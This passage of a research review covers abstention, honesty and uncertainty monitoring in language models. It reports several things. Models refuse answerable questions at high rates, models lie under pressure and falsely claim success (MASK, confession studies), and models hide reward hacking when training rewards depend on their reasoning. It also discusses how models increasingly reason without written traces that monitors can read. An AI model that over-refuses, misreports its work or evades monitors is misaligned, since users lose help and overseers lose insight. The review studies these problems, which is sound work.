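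The researchers taught two reasoning models this format with 1,091 examples, then used reinforcement learning. They compared this method with prompting the model to check for missing information and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions. The table covers questions with insufficient information.

| Model and method | Detected the gap | Abstained | Abstained after detecting |
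|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B, ordinary training | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, ordinary training | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

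The original models answered about 60% of the questions in which they had detected a gap. Judge-Then-Solve nearly eliminated this failure, and the average reply to these questions fell from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. The near-perfect results in the last column are less impressive than they look, though, because the required format makes the model write down its verdict on whether there is a gap and then give a reply that matches it.

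For Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve detected no more gaps than the prompt did. It still missed 27% of them, and an early verdict may be the wrong way to catch those, because some gaps become visible only when the model needs the missing number. Judge-Then-Solve makes early abstention reliable partly by discouraging abstention at that later point. If the model has written "answerable" and then abstains, its reply fails the consistency check and loses the reward for abstaining correctly.

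Judge-Then-Solve also made the models less accurate on questions with enough information. DeepSeek declined 7.6% of them, and its share of right answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. Qwen declined 5.3%, and its share fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. Ordinary training lowered the share by only about 1.5 points in each model. Gu and colleagues consider the loss acceptable where an unsupported answer could do serious harm, as in medicine. Elsewhere, the loss could easily outweigh the benefit if nearly all users ask complete questions. For example, if 2% of questions lacked necessary information, Qwen trained with Judge-Then-Solve would give about 10 fewer unsupported answers per 1,000 questions than the original model, but also about 40 fewer right ones.

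### The price of a needless refusal

Researchers first tried to teach models to abstain by fine-tuning them on examples in which the desired reply was "I don't know", or by adding a special token for that reply to the vocabulary. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reviews the work on example replies and describes the resulting refusals as often formulaic and brittle when the wording or subject of the questions changes. Models trained to decline questions when they did not know the answer became more accurate on the questions they answered, but gave fewer right answers overall.

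Abstain-R1 is a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers trained to abstain and to say what information is missing. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.3, and correctly naming the missing information earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining is penalized. The developers varied this penalty to see how it affected refusals.

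| Penalty for a needless refusal | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| 0 | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Without the penalty, the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered. With a penalty of 1, it declined only slightly more of them than before training and got more of them right. But when Liang and colleagues trained a version without any unanswerable questions, it got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than the version trained to abstain. It declined almost none of the answerable questions, but it also declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

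The penalty also discourages abstention on questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. For the award question, naming Hopfield would score 0 and "I don't know" would score −1, so the reward favours a wrong guess over an honest abstention. Judge-Then-Solve scores these cases in the same way. If u is the chance that a question is unanswerable and q is the chance of being right if it is answerable, then abstaining scores u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1 on average and answering scores (1 − u) × q. (For Abstain-R1, this assumes that the model names the missing information correctly.) Even when q is zero, abstaining scores higher only if u is above one half. These rewards teach a model to recognise defective questions but not its own ignorance, and could make it guess more often when it doesn't know the answer.

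Reinforced Hesitation has the opposite strength, because it penalises every wrong answer whatever its cause. Its reward could cover the award question, but He and colleagues' results on obscure facts suggest that the right reward is of limited use if the training questions differ in kind.

### How far the training transfers

A model that has learned to abstain on one kind of question may have learned only what those questions look like. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested SURE mostly on new questions from the same collections used in training. Gu and colleagues trained mainly on maths and included history, science and medical questions in their tests. This gives stronger evidence about whether abstaining carries over to other subjects, but the averages above also include maths. Mohamadi and colleagues report that a model trained on one set of medical exam questions showed the same trade-off on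 another, but the two sets are fairly similar.

On two benchmarks it had not seen in training, Abstain-R1 declined more of the unanswerable questions than the original model did. The rate rose from 82% to 91% on SelfAware and from 30% to 40% on Abstain-QA. On the researchers' own test, which draws on the same sources as the training data, the gain was 59 points, partly because the original model rarely declined questions in that test. Still, a gain of about 10 points is probably closer to what to expect on unfamiliar questions.

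Stopping a model from outside can also make it refuse too often. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared SURE with the probe of Liu and colleagues, which ends the reasoning when the hidden states indicate an unanswerable question. Qwen3-4B declined 33% of answerable questions with the probe and 18% with SURE, which also produced slightly more correct abstentions. Training seems to work better here, but declining 18% of answerable questions would still frustrate most users.

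### A reward for waiting only when it helps

None of these rewards captures the whole trade-off in the worked example. Mohamadi and colleagues charge for wrong answers but not for time, apart from the length limit. SURE charges for text written after the first doubt, but a wrong answer costs no more than a needless refusal. A simple combination would be

reward = (1 if right, 0 if abstaining, −L if wrong) − c × tokens written

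where c is the cost of a token. Under this reward, a model does best if it keeps reasoning only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. It should immediately decline to name the winner of an award in 2050. On a maths problem it might solve, it should work for a while first, even if its initial chance of success is below the threshold.

To follow that policy, a model has to predict whether reasoning will help, which is different from knowing whether it can answer now. The results of Afzal and colleagues suggest that some of this information is present by the end of the prompt, since their probe predicted success on olympiad problems that the model could rarely solve without reasoning. But the probe was wrong about a quarter of the time, and a model that abstained immediately based on its predictions would give up on many problems it could have solved. For now, the case for training models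 to stop once they find a gap is stronger than the case for training them to abstain before they start reasoning.

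## What an honest statement of knowledge requires

If a model names John Hopfield as the 2010 winner, its statement is false, but whether it is also dishonest depends on what the model believed when it answered. This belief is hard to establish because the signals in the model's hidden states can change between the end of the question and the end of the reply.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

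*Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest model, which asserts what it thinks is true. A model can have either property without the other. If a model believes Hopfield won when Sugeno did, naming Hopfield is honest but wrong, while naming Sugeno to please a user is right but dishonest.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They prompted 30 models with a reason to state something false, then asked about the same fact neutrally. GPT-4o contradicted its neutral answer in 44.5% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

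Calibration describes many answers together, whereas honesty applies to each one. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half of its answers and 30% confident in the other half, and both figures match its accuracy. If it says "60% sure" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but every statement misreports its confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores such mismatches as

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness of a claim − confidence in that claim|

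where decisiveness measures how firmly the model words the claim. The model in the example scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The opposite failure is also possible, since a model that feels 90% sure, says so and is right half the time is honest but badly calibrated.

Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something the model doesn't believe with the intention that someone else will believe it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) drops the requirement of intention and looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements in the final reply that the model believes to be false. The weaker definition suits questions about knowledge better, because a model that names the wrong prizewinner usually shows no sign of intent to mislead.

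### Which belief counts

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. He thought this was because people who assert something imply that they believe it "at the time of speaking". In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) put language models in the position of a speaker who has evidence for a claim but believes it is false, and asked what they could say. The models chose only to deny the claim, so they treated belief rather than evidence as the standard for assertion.

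Tests of honesty often measure a different kind of belief from the one Moore had in mind. Ren and colleagues ask a model about a fact three times in neutral prompts and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. This identifies the model's stable beliefs across sessions, but it can miss temporary departures from them, such as the momentary belief that Yang and Jia found in models that had just given a wrong name.

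A model's beliefs can also change within a session. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. Which line of reasoning the model had written accounted for about half of the variation in its probabilities for a case. A belief measured in a fresh session may therefore differ from the one behind a particular reply.

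For a language model, "the time of speaking" covers many steps. The model can assess a whole name only after writing it, and it can still correct itself until the reply ends. A reasonable rule is that a reply is honest if the model believes its claims when the reply ends. Under this rule, the model can honestly write "Hopfield, no, Sugeno", but it can't honestly leave "Hopfield" uncorrected once it stops believing that answer.

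### Answering despite a forecast of error

Suppose a probe at the last prompt token estimates a 35% chance that the model will answer the award question correctly, and the model replies "John Hopfield" without a hedge. If the 35% is the model's own estimate, the reply expresses far more confidence than the model has. The reply's decisiveness is 1 and the model's confidence is 0.35, so the reply's faithfulness is 0.35.

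Even then, the model is overclaiming, which is milder than lying. It may assign Hopfield a 35% chance of being the right answer and nobody else more than 20%. It would then name Hopfield whenever someone asked neutrally, and Ren and colleagues' method would find no contradiction.

But the forecast may not be a belief. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree has no beliefs about its age. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that carrying information is not enough for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A correctness signal that a probe can read but the model never uses would fail the use criterion.

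If steering the signal changes neither the answer nor the model's stated confidence, the model probably lacks access to its own likely error. If steering does make the model hedge, it can use the signal. The original reply may then reflect a failure of control, in which a stronger tendency to answer outweighed the signal. Asking "how sure are you?" afterwards is a weaker test, because the model may estimate its uncertainty only after reading its own answer.

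### Staying silent about an error

Suppose instead that the model had no doubts until it finished writing "John Hopfield". At the line break, its hidden state shifts to one that would make it reject the answer if asked, but the reply ends there. Under the rule above, this is dishonest by omission, because the model does not correct a claim it no longer believes. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions from their benchmark, so a model could do this constantly and still score well.

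But the model may have had no effective way to put its doubt into words. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, but this training rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. Changing only how the hardware grouped its calculations, which altered tiny rounding errors, made the admission rate vary from 19% to 85%.

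Feng and colleagues then inserted the paragraph break that normally came before a report at the point where one could begin. Admissions became more common and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt incorrect did not make them any more consistent. Some models therefore seem to have stayed silent more because the usual cue for an admission was missing than because they lacked evidence of failure.

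Because a model's habit of staying silent about errors has an arbitrary origin, its silence is poor evidence of what it believes, though that origin doesn't make the silence honest. Feng and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether a silent model recognised its error. In the same 20 runs, models claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. A false claim of success is worse for the user than silence, even if the model believes it.

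### Writing as though undecided

A reasoning model may settle on Sugeno as its answer early and still write "Perhaps it was Hopfield" several more times. Boppana and colleagues found cases like this, where a model's answer was readable long before the text revealed it. If "perhaps" means the model is still undecided, the text is dishonest.

A model's reasoning may not assert anything, though. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar distinction using the example of a student who reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that". With reasoning switched on, models accepted this combination 53 percentage points more often on average than when the student asserted the whole sentence. A model may be no more committed to what it writes in its reasoning than the student is to words read aloud. The definition in *Telling FIBS* covers only statements in the final reply,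 so it would not count a false "perhaps" in a separate block of reasoning.

The model may also have no internal record of having passed the commitment boundary, which Scalena and colleagues find by testing the model from outside. Even with such a record, a model could sensibly check its answer again, as a person may recheck a sum they are confident about. The case for calling the text dishonest is strongest when a product presents it to users as an account of how the model reached its answer.

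### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

All of this assumes that the confidence a model reports is an estimate of whether its answer is right. Kumaran tested that assumption on eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model rated its confidence in an answer and later chose whether to give that answer to a user or abstain.

If the ratings mainly track correctness, they should not predict the later choice much better than they predict whether the answer is right. Kumaran measures the difference as

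decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

For Gemma 4 31B on SimpleQA, the ratings predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 but correctness with only 0.53, a gap of about 0.26. The table gives this gap for the four models that answered without reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

| Model and questions | Confidence in words | Confidence from 0 to 100 | Log-probability confidence |
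|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

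Log-probability confidence predicted the two outcomes about equally well in most cases. In the reasoning models, the gap for confidence stated in words was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. The prompt for the later choice included a false warning that some questions had no correct option. The pattern persisted without this warning, even though GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

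A gap can arise even if the ratings are only estimates of correctness. Suppose a model rates four answers at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and only those rated 0.9 and 0.4 are right. If it abstains whenever its rating is below 0.5, the ratings predict abstention perfectly and score 1. They score 0.75 for predicting correctness, because they rank the right answer higher in three of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The gap is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

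To test this threshold explanation, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness and subtracted the part of each verbal confidence rating that log-probability confidence could predict. If the remainder were only noise, it should predict nothing. In the models without reasoning, it still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead subtracted the part of log-probability confidence that the verbal ratings could predict, the remainder predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

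This rules out noise that affects only the rating, but not a sincere, mistaken estimate that affects both the rating and the choice. For example, a model might overrate answers that contain famous names. It would rate those answers higher and be more willing to give them instead of abstaining, but it would be no more accurate. The remainder would then predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found.

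Kumaran's steering result is ambiguous in the same way. Steering Gemma 4 towards low verbal confidence made it abstain more, even without the part of the direction that overlapped with log-probability confidence. The steering could have made the model less ready to commit to an answer, or it could have given the model a mistaken belief about the answer.

### What "I am 90% sure" tells a user

The practical problem is the same under either interpretation. Suppose a simplified model has only two ratings, "90% sure" and "not sure", and the same AUROCs as Gemma 4 on SimpleQA. It answers 58% of questions correctly and stands by 85% of its answers, close to Gemma 4's actual rates. If it rates 83% of its right answers and 77% of its wrong ones "90% sure", a user can learn the following from the two ratings.

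| What the model says | Chance that the answer is right | Chance that the model stands by it |
|---|---|---|
| "90% sure" | 60% | 95% |
| "Not sure" | 51% | 46% |

The rating is a good predictor of what the model will do next but very weak evidence about who won the award. This example is close to the worst case, since other models and questions gave better results, with AUROCs for correctness of up to 0.77.

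Smolin and Wilder's results are consistent with this, though they may at first seem to contradict it. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including kidney-disease screening and the outcomes of social science experiments. In the most capable models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other replies. Most of those replies were decisions, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet, so the study shows that stated confidence predicts a capable model's behaviour, which fits Kumaran's results. Smolin and Wilder think it is useful to call a state that predicts behaviour so well a belief, whether or not it is accurate.

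If a model's stated confidence reports its belief that its answer is correct, "I am 90% sure" can be honest even if that belief is poorly grounded. If the number expresses only a readiness to commit, the model has answered the wrong question, since Kumaran's prompt asked how likely the answer was to be correct. That would be a failure of self-access, and it would mislead the user no less than a poorly grounded belief.

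Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose defining such statements so that models can make them truthfully. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They argue that models cannot abstain perfectly because confidence signals separate right from wrong answers too poorly. In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. A model that hedged honestly could still give those answers. A model that names Hopfield every time would still be confident and wrong, which they call an honest mistake. Users would also have to learn the new meaning, because most people hear "I am confident" as a claim about the answer.

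### Admitting it afterwards

Another approach is to train the model to report what was wrong with its answer after giving it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report when a system message requests one. The report states what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer.

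In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the lengths wrong, then admitted in the report that it had failed. Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, that is a share of all cases, so if the model misbehaved in 20% of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour.

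Confessions probably help less with wrong facts. OpenAI included hallucinations in its tests and reports that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as the model not recognising its mistake. Yona and colleagues read the underlying research as showing that the ability to confess does not transfer to hallucinations. A model that wrongly names Hopfield as the winner cannot confess the error if it has not detected it, although it could still list the name as uncertain.

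Training a model to admit factual errors may also make it more likely to disclose hidden objectives. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The model then tended to reveal hidden objectives under questioning. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an add-on to report honestly, and keeps it off while the main model answers. Training the add-on therefore can't make the answers worse, but it can't make them more honest either.

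Whether a late admission makes up for an early overclaim depends partly on what the model believed when it answered. If it believed Hopfield was the right name and noticed the error afterwards, honesty requires only a prompt correction. If it already doubted the name, the admission limits the damage but doesn't make the original statement honest. The admission also has to reach the reader before they act on the answer, and a report that only a developer requests may never do so.

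When a model's answer and its confession are rewarded separately, the model can still gain from overclaiming. When OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a reward it could cheat, the answers got worse while the confessions became more accurate. The model could earn one reward for cheating and another for admitting it. For a user, the simplest remedy would be for the model to check its draft and add "but I'm not sure" before anyone sees the answer.

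## Where to monitor a model's uncertainty

A developer who wants to keep wrong answers from users can look for uncertainty at the end of the question, during the reasoning, just after the answer, or in the model's own statement of confidence. Later checks can draw on more information but leave less time to act. If a chat product shows text as the model writes it, a check at the line break after an answer such as "John Hopfield" comes too late, because the user has already read the name.

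| Where to look | What it can reflect | Cost | What can still be prevented | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question and any supplied text | Almost nothing | The whole reply and the time spent on it | Weak on multi-step problems, and may only measure how obscure the question is |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning so far | Almost nothing for a probe, a second model for reading the text | The rest of the reasoning and the answer | The text can lag behind the hidden states, and doubts also come before right answers |
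| Post-answer token | The question, the reasoning and the finished answer | A full answer, plus a delay if the product holds it back | Showing the answer | Misses confident errors, and long replies have no single such token |
| The model's own statement | Whatever the model puts into words | A few more tokens or a second request | Misplaced trust, or showing the answer if the product waits | Can track readiness to stand by an answer better than truth |

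A linear probe needs little compute because it only multiplies one hidden state by a list of weights. In Llama 3.1 8B that takes 4,096 multiplications, while producing a single token uses about 8 billion weights. But a probe requires access to the hidden states. Companies that rent a commercial model usually receive only text, so they rely on the model's own statements and on its written reasoning, if they can see it.

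Written reasoning can make a model look less settled than it is. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states with the text and found that 58% of the mismatches they detected came after the answer had stabilised, while the model was still writing. When they replaced the text of such steps, accuracy was essentially unchanged. A monitor that counts every late "perhaps" as doubt would therefore raise false alarms. The mismatch also tended to be larger on tasks where written reasoning improved accuracy most, so the text may be least timely on those tasks.

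A monitor can find a likely error that the model can't fix. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to find maths reasoning that was likely to fail. The model then asked a "teacher" a question about its own reasoning and used the reply to rewrite the doubtful step. The probe's predictions were reasonably well calibrated, but the interventions broke correct reasoning as often as they fixed incorrect reasoning. In most experiments, the teacher was another copy of the same model, so it had no knowledge that the first copy lacked. When a model is unsure of its answer, it is better to send the question to a search engine or a stronger model.

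### Combining an early and a late check

Suppose a small model would get 700 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong. A probe at the last prompt token flags 60% of the questions the model would get wrong (180) and 20% of those it would get right (140). The system sends these 320 questions to a stronger model with search, which gets 272 right and 48 wrong. The small model answers the other 680 questions and gets 560 right and 120 wrong.

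A second probe now checks those 680 answers at the post-answer token, and the system withholds any answer the probe flags. In a test on all 1,000 questions, this probe flagged 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the two probes' mistakes are independent, the second probe will flag 84 of the 120 wrong answers and miss 36, and it will also flag 56 right answers.

Independence is unlikely, however. An error about a famous name could easily get past both probes, because the name looks familiar before the answer and plausible after it. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that each probe misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

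m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ is 0.4 and m₂ is 0.3. With ρ = 0, the share is 0.12, or 36 of the 300 errors. With ρ = 0.36, it is about 0.20, or 60 errors. The highest possible correlation is about 0.80, when the early probe also misses every error the late probe misses, and 90 errors get through. The table gives the results for the whole system, including the stronger model's 48 errors, and assumes that 56 right answers are withheld in every case.

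| Correlation between misses | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 776 | 84 | 140 |
| 0.36 | 776 | 108 | 116 |
| 0.80 | 776 | 138 | 86 |

The system is still much better than the small model alone, which would show 300 wrong answers. But a developer who assumed independence would expect 84 wrong answers and could get 108 or more. The developer can avoid this mistake by measuring the late probe's detection rate only on questions that the early probe let through. In the middle row, that rate is 50%, although the late probe catches 70% of errors overall.

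Correlated false alarms have the opposite effect. If both probes wrongly flag the same right answers, the early probe will already have sent many of those questions to the stronger model, and the late probe will withhold fewer than 56 right answers. *HARISSA* similarly combines an early and a late probe. Kale successfully trained an early probe to imitate a late one, which suggests that the two signals overlap considerably and that correlated misses are therefore more likely.

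### Invented facts in long answers

A biography may contain fifty names and dates, some right and some invented, so the model has no single point at which to answer or abstain. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore scored every token as the model wrote it, looking for invented entities such as people, dates and citations. They chose entities because these have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a whole claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

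To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers and mark whether it found support. The probe then gives each token i a probability of belonging to an invented entity,

p(i) = σ(w · h(i) + b)

where h(i) is the token's hidden state near the end of the network. The score for an entity is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong, so averaging would dilute the signal.

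The researchers also added small trainable adapters to the model's layers, which improve detection but can change what the model writes. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, comparing both kinds of probe with the best of three uncertainty measures. Two of these measures use token probabilities, and the third uses disagreement in meaning among sampled answers.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
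|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Competition maths | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe's advantage is largest for long answers. A model may be uncertain about many tokens in a long answer only because there are several good ways to phrase a sentence, so token probabilities are a poor guide to which facts it invented. On trivia, the probe's advantage depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple measure of next-token uncertainty did slightly better than the probe (0.938 against 0.918).

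In long answers, the probe with adapters caught about 70% of invented entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 40 supported entities and 10 invented ones, it would flag about 7 of the invented ones and 4 of the supported ones, which is useful if the product highlights them for a reader to check. Stopping the answer at the first flag would be a bad policy, because an answer with 40 supported entities and no invented ones would finish only 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰, if the false alarms were independent).

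Obeso and colleagues tested stopping on SimpleQA's short questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" if any token scored too high. Without stopping, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the method too unreliable for production use.

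The labels are also noisy. When the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Looking for invented entities can also miss errors about how real things are related. For example, a sentence that gives John Hopfield the 2010 award contains a real person and a real award.

A later paper, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports significantly better detection. The network still scores tokens, so it is still difficult to decide where a false claim begins and ends.

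### Transfer to new tasks and models

A direction learned from trivia was close to useless on maths word problems when read at the last prompt token. The linear probes of Obeso and colleagues did much better on competition maths, with AUROCs of 0.845 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.864 for Llama 3.3 70B, although their training data contained no maths problems. One likely reason is that these probes score the solution itself, where a mistake may be visible, instead of predicting correctness from the question. They also had more varied training data and were tested on different maths problems, so token position may not explain the whole gap.

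Probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones. Those trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and more trivia examples didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia. A developer who wants to monitor long reports therefore needs labelled long reports, which are much more expensive to produce than labelled trivia answers.

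The probes also worked on text by other models. When a model read another model's answers, its probe usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on the reading model's own answers. A company could therefore use an open model to check text from a closed one. The result also suggests that the probes rely largely on general signs that a claim is false or implausible. They may detect errors well without revealing much about what the model that wrote the text knew.

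### Guessing rates in late 2026

How much a monitor helps depends on how often the model guesses. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this on its AA-Omniscience test. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm reports the share that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. A model can know many facts and still guess on most of the questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on the test, but the model's guessing rate at maximum effort was 59% in November 2026. In October, the firm measured rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

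Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a monitor flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the first model guesses on 59% of the remaining 400 questions, it gives 236 wrong answers, and the monitor flags 165 of them, along with 60 right answers. If the second guesses on only 4%, it gives 16 wrong answers. The monitor would flag 11 of those and still flag 60 right answers, so most developers of such a model would do better without the monitor or with a much stricter threshold.

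### Reasoning that is not written down

Reading uncertainty from text works only if the model writes its doubts down. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended monitoring written reasoning, but warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the ability to do it may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning worked better than watching a model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

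Newer models need less written reasoning to solve problems. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site Ifeng Tech reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

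*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models that predict ordinary text more accurately after pretraining can also do more without written reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also let models do more without it. A blog post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If so, it would run the same layers several times for each token, like the model that Kirin tested, and could reuse a result from its upper layers without writing it down.

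AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes among the things monitoring should detect, so these trends matter for uncertainty as well as misconduct. If a model compares Hopfield and Sugeno without writing either name, a text monitor receives only a short, confident reply, with no hesitation to detect. The maths test measures what a model can do without writing, but it doesn't measure how often a model leaves out a doubt it would once have expressed. A lack of written doubt is now weaker evidence that the model is sure, but how much weaker is unknown.

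Probes could still work, because unwritten reasoning has to pass through the hidden states. If more of the reasoning happens before the model writes its first word, a probe at the last prompt token might become more accurate. But most of the probe results come from much smaller open models, and with a looped model, researchers would also have to choose which pass to probe.

### Training on a probe's output

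A developer with a good probe may want to train the model by rewarding replies that the probe rates as reliable. This training could reduce the model's errors, or it could leave the errors in place and shift the hidden states so that the probe scores them better. A linear probe reads only one direction among thousands in the hidden state, so information about reliability could remain in other directions after the probe stops detecting it.

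Something similar has happened with written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run where the training reward depended partly on the chain of thought. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) rose by 26%, while words related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This evidence is about text, and a probe may be easier or harder to defeat.

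Other results are more encouraging. Prasad and colleagues reduced hallucinations by using probes as a source of reward, so a model can respond to such training by becoming more accurate. We can't infer from that result how well the same probes would detect the errors that remained. Yang and Jia's probes improved after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning used correctness labels, not the probes' scores.

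Training can also aim to make a model easier to monitor without using any monitor's output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's final output. Training with this reward made both text monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses. Whether it would also help them predict wrong answers remains to be tested.

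How a developer applies the probe probably matters too. If the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model that processes the finished text, the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write errors that the probe doesn't detect. To check for this, a developer could keep a second probe out of training and regularly compare both probes' results with newly marked answers. If the training probe detects fewer errors while the marked answers contain as many as before, it is no longer a reliable monitor.
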